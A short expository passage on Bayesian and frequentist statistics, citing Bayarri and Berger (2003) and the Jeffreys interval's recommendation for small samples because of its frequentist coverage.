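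Bayarri and Berger (2003) argue that the Bayesian and frequentist approaches are each essential to the full development of the other, and that statisticians now disagree much less about methods, though the philosophical debate continues. The Jeffreys interval, for example, is derived from a Bayesian prior, and Brown and colleagues recommended it for small samples because of its frequentist coverage.
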